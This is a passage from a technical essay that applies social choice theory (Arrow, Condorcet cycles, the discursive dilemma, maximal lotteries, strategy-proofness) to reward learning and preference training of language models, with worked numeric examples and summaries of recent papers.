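The lower bound in the last row comes from the main theorem of Dong and colleagues. It has one term for the average squared gap between p and $\tilde p$, and another for how often three random answers form a Condorcet cycle and how large the majorities in it are. As the encoder becomes richer, the first term shrinks and the guaranteed minimum for the second grows, because cycles that averaging had hidden become visible. In the example, the bound includes nearly all of the loss from discarded information but only about a third of the loss from the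 cycle, so it falls even though the actual loss stays the same.

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings, and human comparisons of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). They used pretrained sentence encoders and varied the number of feature dimensions the scores could depend on. With more dimensions, less information was discarded but more disagreement was left unfitted. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

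A richer encoder doesn't necessarily make the problem harder. If it keeps all the old distinctions, the final layer can ignore the new ones and reproduce the old scores, so the best possible fit to the same comparisons can't get worse. Where the total rose, the likely cause is how the researchers obtained the scores, for example by gradient descent that stopped short of the best fit. A richer encoder can still do worse on new comparisons through ordinary overfitting, which can happen even if all annotators agree.

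Scores can also fail to fit disagreement that involves no cycle. In the earlier example with five annotators, the majorities form no cycle, but the excess loss is 0.074, about twice that of the cycle. The lower bound misses this loss because its second term counts only cycles. The bound also applies only to scores whose predictions are no more lopsided than the actual shares. The best fit here doesn't meet that condition, because it predicts that 78% of annotators prefer A to C when 60% do.

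Training the encoder and the final layer together may not find a good balance. Dong and colleagues model repeated rounds in which the mix of answers shifts towards those with high scores and the reward model then learns from the new mix. They prove that neither the encoder's error nor the frequency of cycles is certain to fall from one round to the next. The process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same score. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose.

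### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models can also inherit a tendency to favour some values over others. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma language models. They used 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

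The models based on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", higher than the models based on Gemma did, and ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The differences were medium-sized. Pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words.

To rule out differences in training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed only during the first third of training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. Reward models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after that many comparisons. Two reward models from another team showed a large gap after more than 630,000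 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

Two developers could therefore hire the same annotators and still get different rankings because they chose different base models. This violates neutrality, the requirement in May's theorem that a rule treat all options alike, but it violates none of Arrow's conditions, which allow a rule to have a built-in default.

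The experiments don't show that the people who wrote Llama's pretraining text care more about agency than those who wrote Gemma's, because the two companies also made different choices about filtering, network design and much else. One-word answers are also an artificial test, though they let researchers check every possible answer.

### How the penalty combines authors and annotators

The penalty for drift is easier to analyse, because the earlier formula with $e^{\beta r}$ gives the exact optimum. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of answer y in the starting model, $r(y)$ its score, and $\pi(y)$ its probability after training. Developers choose $\pi$ to maximise

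$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model and, as before, a larger β means a weaker penalty. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Solving this for the score gives $r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log Z\big]$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

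$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

Only the last sum depends on $\pi$. It is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses β for the weight of the penalty, so its formula contains $e^{r/\beta}$. A β of 0.1 in that paper is equivalent to a β of 10 here.

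Suppose the starting model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the scores are those fitted to the five annotators:

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | Final probability, β = 1 | Final probability, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 52% | 7% |
| B | 30% | 0.31 | 42% | 93% |
| C | 20% | −1.24 | 6% | about 0% |

A remains the most likely answer under the stronger penalty because it was more likely in the starting model, but B overtakes it under the weaker penalty because B has the highest score. The switch happens when β is about 1.65, so this apparently technical setting determines whether the most likely answer follows the starting model or the reward model.

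The scores in the table assume that annotators compared every pair equally often. If the starting model wrote the answers for comparison, A and B would get the same score, because C makes up exactly 20% of those answers. A would then keep its five-to-three lead over B at any value of β.

A, B and C are best treated as kinds of answer, because the probability of one particular text is a poor measure of how common its view is. In experiments with two older models, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to the same prompt and found that the starting model often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. The reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason, since each additional token lowers a text's probability. They call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which an answer that starts with almost no probability stays there however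 much annotators like it.

### What the combined result satisfies

Like a logarithmic pool, the formula multiplies, so an answer with zero probability in the starting model still has zero probability in the finished one. This gives the starting model a veto that no author had in pretraining.

As Halpern and colleagues point out, Borda count determines how answers rank by their gain in probability relative to the starting model, but not how they rank by final probability. The trained model can therefore violate a unanimous preference that the scores respect if the starting model leans the other way. For example, all five annotators prefer B to C, but if C starts out ten times as likely as B, it is still about twice as likely after training with β at 1.

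When the annotators' preferences form a symmetric Condorcet cycle, the scores are equal, so the outcome depends only on the starting model, whatever the value of β. The people who wrote the pretraining text then break the tie among the annotators' preferences, although nobody chose them to do so.

If authors and annotators mostly prefer the same answer, multiplying their odds exaggerates the majority. Suppose 60% of each group favours A over B. The starting odds are 1.5 to 1, and the scores multiply them by 1.5 when β is 1, which gives A a probability of 69%. When β is 10, the probability is about 99%. Multiplying odds makes sense for two independent pieces of evidence about one fact, but here it counts similar opinions twice.

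The same effect can make coherent probabilities incoherent. In the factory-farming example, the pooled probabilities were 2/3 for each of the premises P and Q and 1/3 for the conclusion R. Suppose the three authors also serve as annotators and choose "yes" or "no" for each proposition according to their own views. With β at 1, training moves the probabilities to 80% for each premise and 20% for R. But anyone who is 80% confident of each premise must be at least 60% confident of R. The discursive dilemma had affected only yes-or-no verdicts, and now it affects the probabilities too.

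In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the best average utility a model could achieve with the worst-case average under reward learning. They assume that annotators disagree and that each chooses more reliably between two answers when the difference in utility is larger. If the model may move any distance from its starting version, the ratio between the two averages has an upper limit that depends on how sharply annotators' choices respond to utility. If the model must stay close, the ratio can grow exponentially with that sharpness, even when the comparison is with the best model that stays equally close, and for some ways of selecting the pairs of answers it has no limit. This is probably because a model that must stay close spreads its probability over several answers and so depends on the sizes of all their scores, while an unconstrained model only needs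 its top-scoring answer to be good.

### Which stage sets a model's values

The starting model in the formula is usually a pretrained model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how this fine-tuning changes the views models express. They trained Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters and regularly asked them 550 questions on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

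Fine-tuning changed the models' views early and sometimes strongly. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give neutral answers about immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This shift came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model became 15 points more likely to give supportive answers after training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration.

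Bhatia and colleagues conclude that subsequent preference training on two popular datasets changed little, but this understates some of their results. One method made a model 27 points more supportive on climate change, and the version with a reward model and a penalty shifted it by 20 points. Most shifts were smaller, plausibly because, as the researchers found, the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets rarely took different sides.

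They then wrote pairs of answers that did take opposite sides. Training with a reward model and a penalty still barely changed the model's views on immigration. A weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, as the formula predicts. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, had more effect. It strongly reinforced a view the fine-tuned model already tended to express, but moved the model only partway towards an unpopular one.

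These experiments suggest that much of what the penalty preserves comes from fine-tuning. But some tendencies from pretraining evidently survive fine-tuning, since Christian and colleagues found the difference between Llama and Gemma in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned versions.

### How much disagreement is left

Most of the evidence suggests that the range of views a model reflects shrinks, which need not happen when its average view changes. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared models with the spread of people's responses, mostly on surveys and similar data, and reports that instruction-tuned models matched that spread less well than pretrained models did on every task.

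Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, located the loss by testing versions of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

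| Stage | Reasoning model | Instruction model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Direct preference optimisation | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity retained | 38% | 34% |

The largest losses of diversity came from fine-tuning, before any preference training. The reasoning model was fine-tuned on example answers from just two other language models, which may explain why it lost so much at that stage. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the diversity on average. The reasoning model's reinforcement learning had no penalty for drift, so the formula above doesn't describe that stage.

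Some loss of diversity is welcome, since a model's answers also become less varied when it stops making arithmetic mistakes. That justification is weaker for PRISM, a set of prompts on contested values, where the reasoning model lost 78% of its diversity. Its answers to these prompts still often contradicted each other, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this reflected several points of view or inconsistency.

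*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the verdicts of models and people. The researchers collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with 51,776 human judgments on whether the poster was in the wrong. They had a separate model rewrite the posts to make them harder to recognise, then asked ten models for as many judgments on each dilemma as people had given.

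The models came close to the human split when nearly everyone agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the share of favourable verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. On an evenly split dilemma, a model that always gave the same verdict would be off by about 50 points, while one that matched the split perfectly would still be off by about 10 points by chance, because there were only about 32 judgments per dilemma. The models therefore failed to reproduce much of the human disagreement.

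Russo and colleagues tested only finished models, so their study doesn't show at which stage of training the disagreement disappeared. An ideal pretrained model would reproduce the split among the people who wrote about such dilemmas. Testing base models on the same dilemmas would show how closely they match that split.

Models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 categories. The ten most common categories made up 82% of the models' mentions but only 35% of people's. Nine of the ten were the same for both, but their order differed. People mentioned honesty more often than well-being, while models mentioned well-being more than twice as often as honesty. Training that amplified all popular values equally would have preserved their order, so it can't explain this difference.

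## Whether the remedies for the two limits conflict

For rankings without ties, Arrow's theorem follows from the theorem about strongly connected agendas, so the two results can't contradict each other. But the advice people draw from them might still conflict. Someone worried about discursive dilemmas may tell developers to settle the premises and derive the conclusion from them, while someone worried about Arrow's theorem may tell them to follow annotators' comparisons more faithfully. In the factory-farming example, these recommendations lead to opposite verdicts.

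### Opposite verdicts from the same three people

Authors 1 and 2 accept P (causing suffering for mere pleasure is wrong), and Authors 1 and 3 accept Q (factory farming causes such suffering). All three agree that R (factory farming is wrong) is true exactly when P and Q are both true. Deciding the premises first by majority therefore commits the model to R. But if the same three people compare the answers "R" and "not R" as annotators, Authors 2 and 3 choose "not R", so its fitted score is log 2 higher than the score for "R".

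Suppose developers fine-tune a model on premise-first reasoning until it affirms each of P, Q and R 90% of the time. They then train it on the three people's comparisons, with the usual penalty for drift. Each unit of β, which is larger when the penalty is weaker, doubles the odds of P and Q and halves the odds of R:

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| After premise-first fine-tuning | 90% | 90% | 90% |
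| After preference training, β = 1 | 95% | 95% | 82% |
| After preference training, β = 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.9% |

Once β exceeds about 3.2, the model usually affirms both premises and denies the conclusion, so preference training has brought back the contradiction that fine-tuning removed.

Comparing "R" with "not R" amounts to voting on R, so this is not a clash between preferences and judgments, though it looks like one. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List calls the two methods the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures and links them to two views of politics. On the minimal liberal view, a group should decide what to do and leave its members' reasons private. On the comprehensive deliberative view, it should also decide on its reasons and defend them in public.

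The procedures can disagree often. List reports that if every combination of views on two premises is equally likely, the share of combinations that produce a disagreement approaches 25% as the group grows. The corresponding figure for Condorcet cycles among three options is about 9%. If each person accepts each premise independently with a probability between 0.5 and 0.71, the procedures are almost certain to disagree in a large group, because most people accept each premise but fewer than half accept both.

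Premise-first voting can overrule a unanimous group. Suppose one author opposes factory farming only because it is cruel, another only because it pollutes, and a third only because it spreads disease. A majority rejects each reason, so if these are the only possible reasons, the model concludes that factory farming is acceptable, even though all three authors think it is wrong. List's example is a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat but votes down every proposed reason for doing so. A reward model that can give each answer any score would follow the unanimous verdict.

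### Repairs to the reward model

One group of repairs makes the scores follow majorities. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers already replace the annotators' split with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This turns Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise majority votes they win. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* reports that the modified loss proposed by Xiao, Shi and colleagues has the same effect. In the example of the five annotators, three ranked the answers A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. Copeland's rule puts A first, while the standard fit puts B first. But Copeland's rule counts a 51% majority as heavily as a unanimous one, and it still violates independence.

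Win counts change in jumps, which makes them awkward to use in training. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) propose smooth losses for Copeland's rule and for Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest of the annotators' comparisons. Their Copeland loss stops rewarding a larger lead once the lead is clear. They prove that it correctly identifies which answer the majority prefers in any single pair.

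The name seems to be wrong for a whole set of answers. If the loss levels off immediately and the penalty on large leads is negligible, minimising the loss minimises the number of comparisons that the scores get wrong. This is Kemeny's objective, and Kemeny's rule and the named rule can choose different answers.

Respecting majorities can also undermine unanimity. Ge and colleagues prove that if each score must be a weighted sum of fixed features, any rule that uses only the direction of each majority will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the answers that some choice of weights can put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the best Copeland score. The rule is guaranteed to respect both unanimity and majorities, assuming every annotator's own ranking comes from a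 weighted sum of the same features.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that more flexible reward models can still violate unanimous preferences, whether their scores come from polynomials of any fixed degree or from simple neural networks of any fixed width. Changing the data works better, at least in an idealised case. Weighted-sum scores respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two answers in each comparison are always the same distance apart.

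Majority preferences can still lose in that case, which is probably not a fault, according to the paper. If 51% of annotators care about one feature and 49% about another, following the majority on every comparison means ignoring the 49% entirely. A shift of two percentage points in opinion would then reverse the scores, and many people would prefer a compromise.

*Axiom Satisfiability*, from October 2026, offers an algorithm that works with whatever comparisons developers have. The algorithm adds a correction, called slack, to each answer's weighted sum. For example, if three answers have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, no weight can put the middle answer first, but a slack of just over 1 can. The algorithm finds the smallest total slack that lets the scores match all unanimous preferences and the majority preferences. If the majority preferences form a cycle, it drops enough of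 them to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one.

Slack belongs to particular answers, so it doesn't help with scoring new ones. A second version of the algorithm therefore also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong without slack. On a real dataset with separate labels from each annotator, the resulting scores had 16% fewer violations than the standard fit.

Halpern and colleagues describe another repair, for near-copies of the same answer. The loss gives less weight to answers in crowded regions of the space of possible answers, so adding a paraphrase barely changes the scores. This guarantee requires similar answers to get similar votes. It wouldn't cover the five annotators if C were a bad paraphrase of B, because all five prefer B to C.

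None of this helps with P, Q and R. With only two answers to compare, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all follow the majority, and the authors have no unanimous preference for a rule to preserve. The scores give a transitive ranking for each prompt, as Arrow requires, but P, Q and R are separate prompts and nothing in the loss connects them. Training the model to follow majorities more closely therefore makes it reproduce the contradiction between them more accurately.

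### Lotteries over answers

Scores can't represent a Condorcet cycle, so some researchers do without them. In Nash learning from human feedback, developers look for a model whose answers people prefer at least half the time to those of any rival model. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer an answer from model $\pi$ to one from model $\pi'$, the aim is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

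With a single prompt and no penalty for drift, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery. It gives all the probability to a Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise spreads it over several answers.

When three answers form a cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. The three annotators who disagreed about factory-farmed meat produced equal margins, so each answer gets a third. If 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, the probabilities are 20% for A, 60% for B and 20% for C. B is the most likely because A, the only answer that beats it, loses heavily to C.

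*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* shows that the result still holds when some annotators are indifferent, as long as they choose at random. The method also still picks a Condorcet winner under many changes to how it converts preferences into payoffs. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that mixing answers when there is no Condorcet winner requires a further condition. Even then, the mixture can exclude someone's favourite. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* gives an example with a cycle of four answers, in which three each get a probability of one third and the fourth gets zero.

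Lotteries have a better guarantee on welfare than scores do. Gölz and colleagues studied the ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves in its worst case, and Halpern and colleagues report further bounds on it. For Nash learning, the ratio is about η/2 when η, the sharpness of annotators' choices, is large. No method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a lower ratio. For ordinary reward learning without a drift penalty, the ratio is at least about η.

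Lotteries drop the requirement that the collective ranking be complete and transitive. This is a reasonable response to a cycle, but it makes a discursive dilemma worse. When a question has two possible answers, a maximal lottery gives the majority's choice a probability of 100%, so the model always contradicts itself by affirming P and Q and denying R. Answers sampled from the ideal pretrained model contradict each other only about half the time.

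Lotteries work better if annotators compare whole positions, such as "P and Q, and therefore R". Suppose people prefer positions that differ from their own on fewer of the three propositions. One maximal lottery then gives each author's position an equal chance, and every answer is consistent. An ordinary reward model fitted to the same comparisons would score the positions of Authors 2 and 3 highest. Both positions are also consistent, but they deny R, so the result still conflicts with premise-first voting.

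### Repairs to collective judgments

The premises-first method gives up independence, because the collective view on R no longer depends on people's views on R. Developers already use something like it when they ask the public to vote on a constitution's principles and have the model derive verdicts from those principles.

Preference comparisons between answers don't divide naturally into premises and conclusions, so someone has to choose which pairs to settle first. When majority preferences form a cycle, that choice determines which answer wins. In the cycle over factory-farmed meat, majorities prefer A to B and B to C. Settling those pairs first puts A on top and C at the bottom, although two of the three annotators prefer C to A. Settling B against C and C against A first puts B on top.

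**The nearest consistent set.** Another way to give up independence is to choose the consistent judgment set that is closest overall to people's own. Let $d(J, J_i)$ be the number of propositions on which the collective set J and person i's set $J_i$ differ, counting a proposition and its negation once. The rule minimises

$$\sum_i d(J, J_i).$$

On the agenda of ranking propositions, the consistent judgment sets are the rankings, and the distance between two of them is the number of pairs that they order differently. If $n(y,x)$ people rank y above x, the total becomes

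$$\sum_i d(J, J_i) = \sum_{x \text{ above } y \text{ in } J} n(y,x),$$

which is the number of disagreements that Kemeny's rule minimises. A remedy for the discursive dilemma thus becomes an established voting rule when one applies it to preferences. The two standard paradoxes even give the same numbers:

| Collective view | Disagreements over P, Q and R | Disagreements over A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
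| The majority's view, which is inconsistent | 3 | 3 |
| Any one of the three people's own views | 4 | 4 |
| Any other consistent view | 5 | 5 |

In both cases, requiring consistency adds one disagreement, and Kemeny's rule leaves the three people tied. When there is a Condorcet winner, the rule puts it first. With the five annotators, the ranking A, B, C has four disagreements, compared with five for B, A, C and six for B, C, A.

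The rule works at both stages, but its result depends on how one divides an issue into propositions. Suppose the agenda also includes a restatement of R, such as "it is wrong to run a factory farm". Author 1's position now has six disagreements, while those of Authors 2 and 3 have five each, so the rule denies R even though nobody has changed their mind. Near-copies of answers cause a similar problem for Borda count.

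**Abstention.** A model that accepts only what a large enough majority accepts gives up completeness. Here it would take no position on P, Q or R. Abstention is hard to carry over to reward learning, because giving answers equal scores leaves the choice between them to the starting model, and so defers to whoever wrote the training text.

Annotators also treat an answer that takes no side as one more option, and they may not like it. In the cycle over factory-farmed meat, answer B sets out the arguments on each side, and two of the three annotators prefer A's outright condemnation. Preference training could therefore penalise a model for abstaining, even when abstaining keeps its judgments consistent.

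### Misreporting and flooding

Borda count can reward annotators for misreporting their preferences. Among the five annotators, B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If two of the three annotators who prefer A keep it first but falsely rank C above B, B drops to 5 points and A wins.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a case in which ordinary pooled reward learning is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains from such lies. In this case, the trained model chooses between pairs of answers like those in training, picking each answer with its fitted probability. The paper also assumes that annotators make no errors and that their utilities and the scores are weighted sums of the same features.

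The five annotators illustrate why, assuming the reward model can give each answer any score. The fitted scores reproduce each answer's total share of wins. When the liar ranks C above B, A's total stays the same and wins only move from B to C, which the liar likes less than B. The incentive to lie returns if further training makes the language model favour the top-scoring answer, because the lie can then make A win outright. Reward learning's vulnerability to lying therefore depends partly on how hard developers optimise against the scores.

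The same paper examines two families of rules that are always strategy-proof under its assumptions about utility. One settles each query by a separate vote in which extra support never hurts an answer. The other, random dictatorship, follows one randomly chosen person. Its worst-case loss of welfare is unlimited, because a small group may care intensely about something when most people weakly prefer the opposite. The paper's data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers did not show this pattern, and the losses there were limited.

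*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses annotators who manipulate noisy comparisons. Its method estimates each annotator's preferences separately and uses a median, which limits the effect of exaggeration. Annotators can gain less from lying as the amount of data grows, provided that each annotator's comparisons cover enough of the model's possible behaviour.

For judgments, List presents a definition of manipulation from his work with Dietrich on strategy-proof judgment aggregation. A person can manipulate a rule if misreporting some judgments makes the group's view on a proposition match their own. This can't happen if the rule is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the group's view on a proposition depends only on people's votes on that proposition, and monotonicity means that extra support never turns acceptance into rejection, so voting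 against one's own view can't help it. Independence alone isn't enough, because under the parity rule, which accepts a proposition if an odd number of people do, a supporter can sometimes get a proposition accepted by voting against it.

People can manipulate premise-first voting by lying about the premises. Author 2 can prevent the group from accepting R by pretending to reject P, and Author 3 can do so by pretending to reject Q. List reports that if people care mainly about the verdict, their best strategy is to vote for every premise if they accept R and against every premise otherwise. Premise-first voting then always gives the same verdict as a vote on R. The two remedies no longer conflict, but only because the votes on the premises no longer reflect what people think of them. People who care most about the premises have no reason to lie.

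These results suggest a conflict between resisting manipulation and staying consistent. Voting separately on each query is strategy-proof, but with P, Q and R as the queries it reproduces the discursive dilemma. Dietrich and List proved more generally that, for premises and a conclusion, no strategy-proof rule treats people equally, respects unanimity and gives complete and consistent judgments whatever people's views are.

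Strategy-proofness also assumes that everyone has a fixed number of votes, which isn't true in pretraining. If the three authors start with equal amounts of text, Author 1 can make R the most probable answer by writing more than twice as much as before, without writing anything false. Developers can cap how many comparisons one annotator makes, but it is much harder to tell how many web pages come from the same campaign.

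### Truth, fairness and welfare

The better remedy depends on what aggregation is supposed to achieve. If there is a fact about whether factory farming is wrong, one can judge a rule by how often it gives the right answer. List compares the two procedures using Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, if judges are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows.

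Suppose each person judges P correctly 65% of the time and Q correctly 65% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, a person accepts both only 42% of the time, so most people will probably reject a true conclusion. The chances that the group accepts R are as follows:

| | 3 people | 101 people |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on the premises | 52% | over 99% |
| Voting on R | 38% | about 6% |

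Premise-first voting also accepts more false conclusions. If P is true and Q is false, three people voting on the premises accept R 20% of the time, compared with 13% when they vote on R directly. Someone who thinks condoning a grave wrong is worse than condemning a harmless practice has a further reason to vote on the premises first.

The advantage reverses when the conclusion is easier to judge than the reasons for it. List imagines experts who can usually tell that a space shuttle is unsafe but can't agree on which part is faulty. If they vote on each part separately, they approve every part and launch the shuttle. Moral judgment may sometimes work this way, if people can recognise a practice as wrong without knowing which principle explains it. Annotators' verdicts would then be better evidence than their views on premises.

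The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz made a similar comparison in 2006 and found that voting on the conclusion can do better than voting on the premises, even when people judge each premise well. They measured reliability by the overall chance of a correct verdict, which List questions because it can make a useless procedure look good. For example, a medical test that always comes back negative is almost always right about a very rare disease.

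List restricts his analysis to factual matters. Q is at least partly factual, but P isn't in any ordinary sense. Applying the jury theorem to P requires assuming that moral claims can be true and that people are better than chance at recognising which ones are. The theorem also requires independent judgments, but writers on factory farming read and repeat each other. The case for premise-first voting is therefore strongest where people disagree about facts, such as how much the animals suffer.

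If people want different things, there may be no correct answer, and it makes more sense to judge a rule by its fairness or by how well off it leaves them. *Algorithmic Impact* measured how well off different rules left 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Under pooled reward learning, random dictatorship and even the rule that maximised total utility, some annotators were worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare.

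Fairness and truth also require different data. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first answer. Identifying such cases takes more than one comparison per annotator, though two can be enough under mild conditions. A developer who cares about truth would instead want more independent judgments on the premises.

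The minimal liberal view gives a good reason to collect only verdicts when people can't agree on why something is wrong. List notes that people can share a commitment to human rights while disagreeing about where those rights come from, and an official answer to that question might alienate some of them. But a chatbot's users can always ask for its reasons, which a legislature can decline to give. A chatbot whose annotators reward "not R" will eventually have to answer questions about P and Q. It must then either reject a premise that most of the annotators accept or contradict itself.
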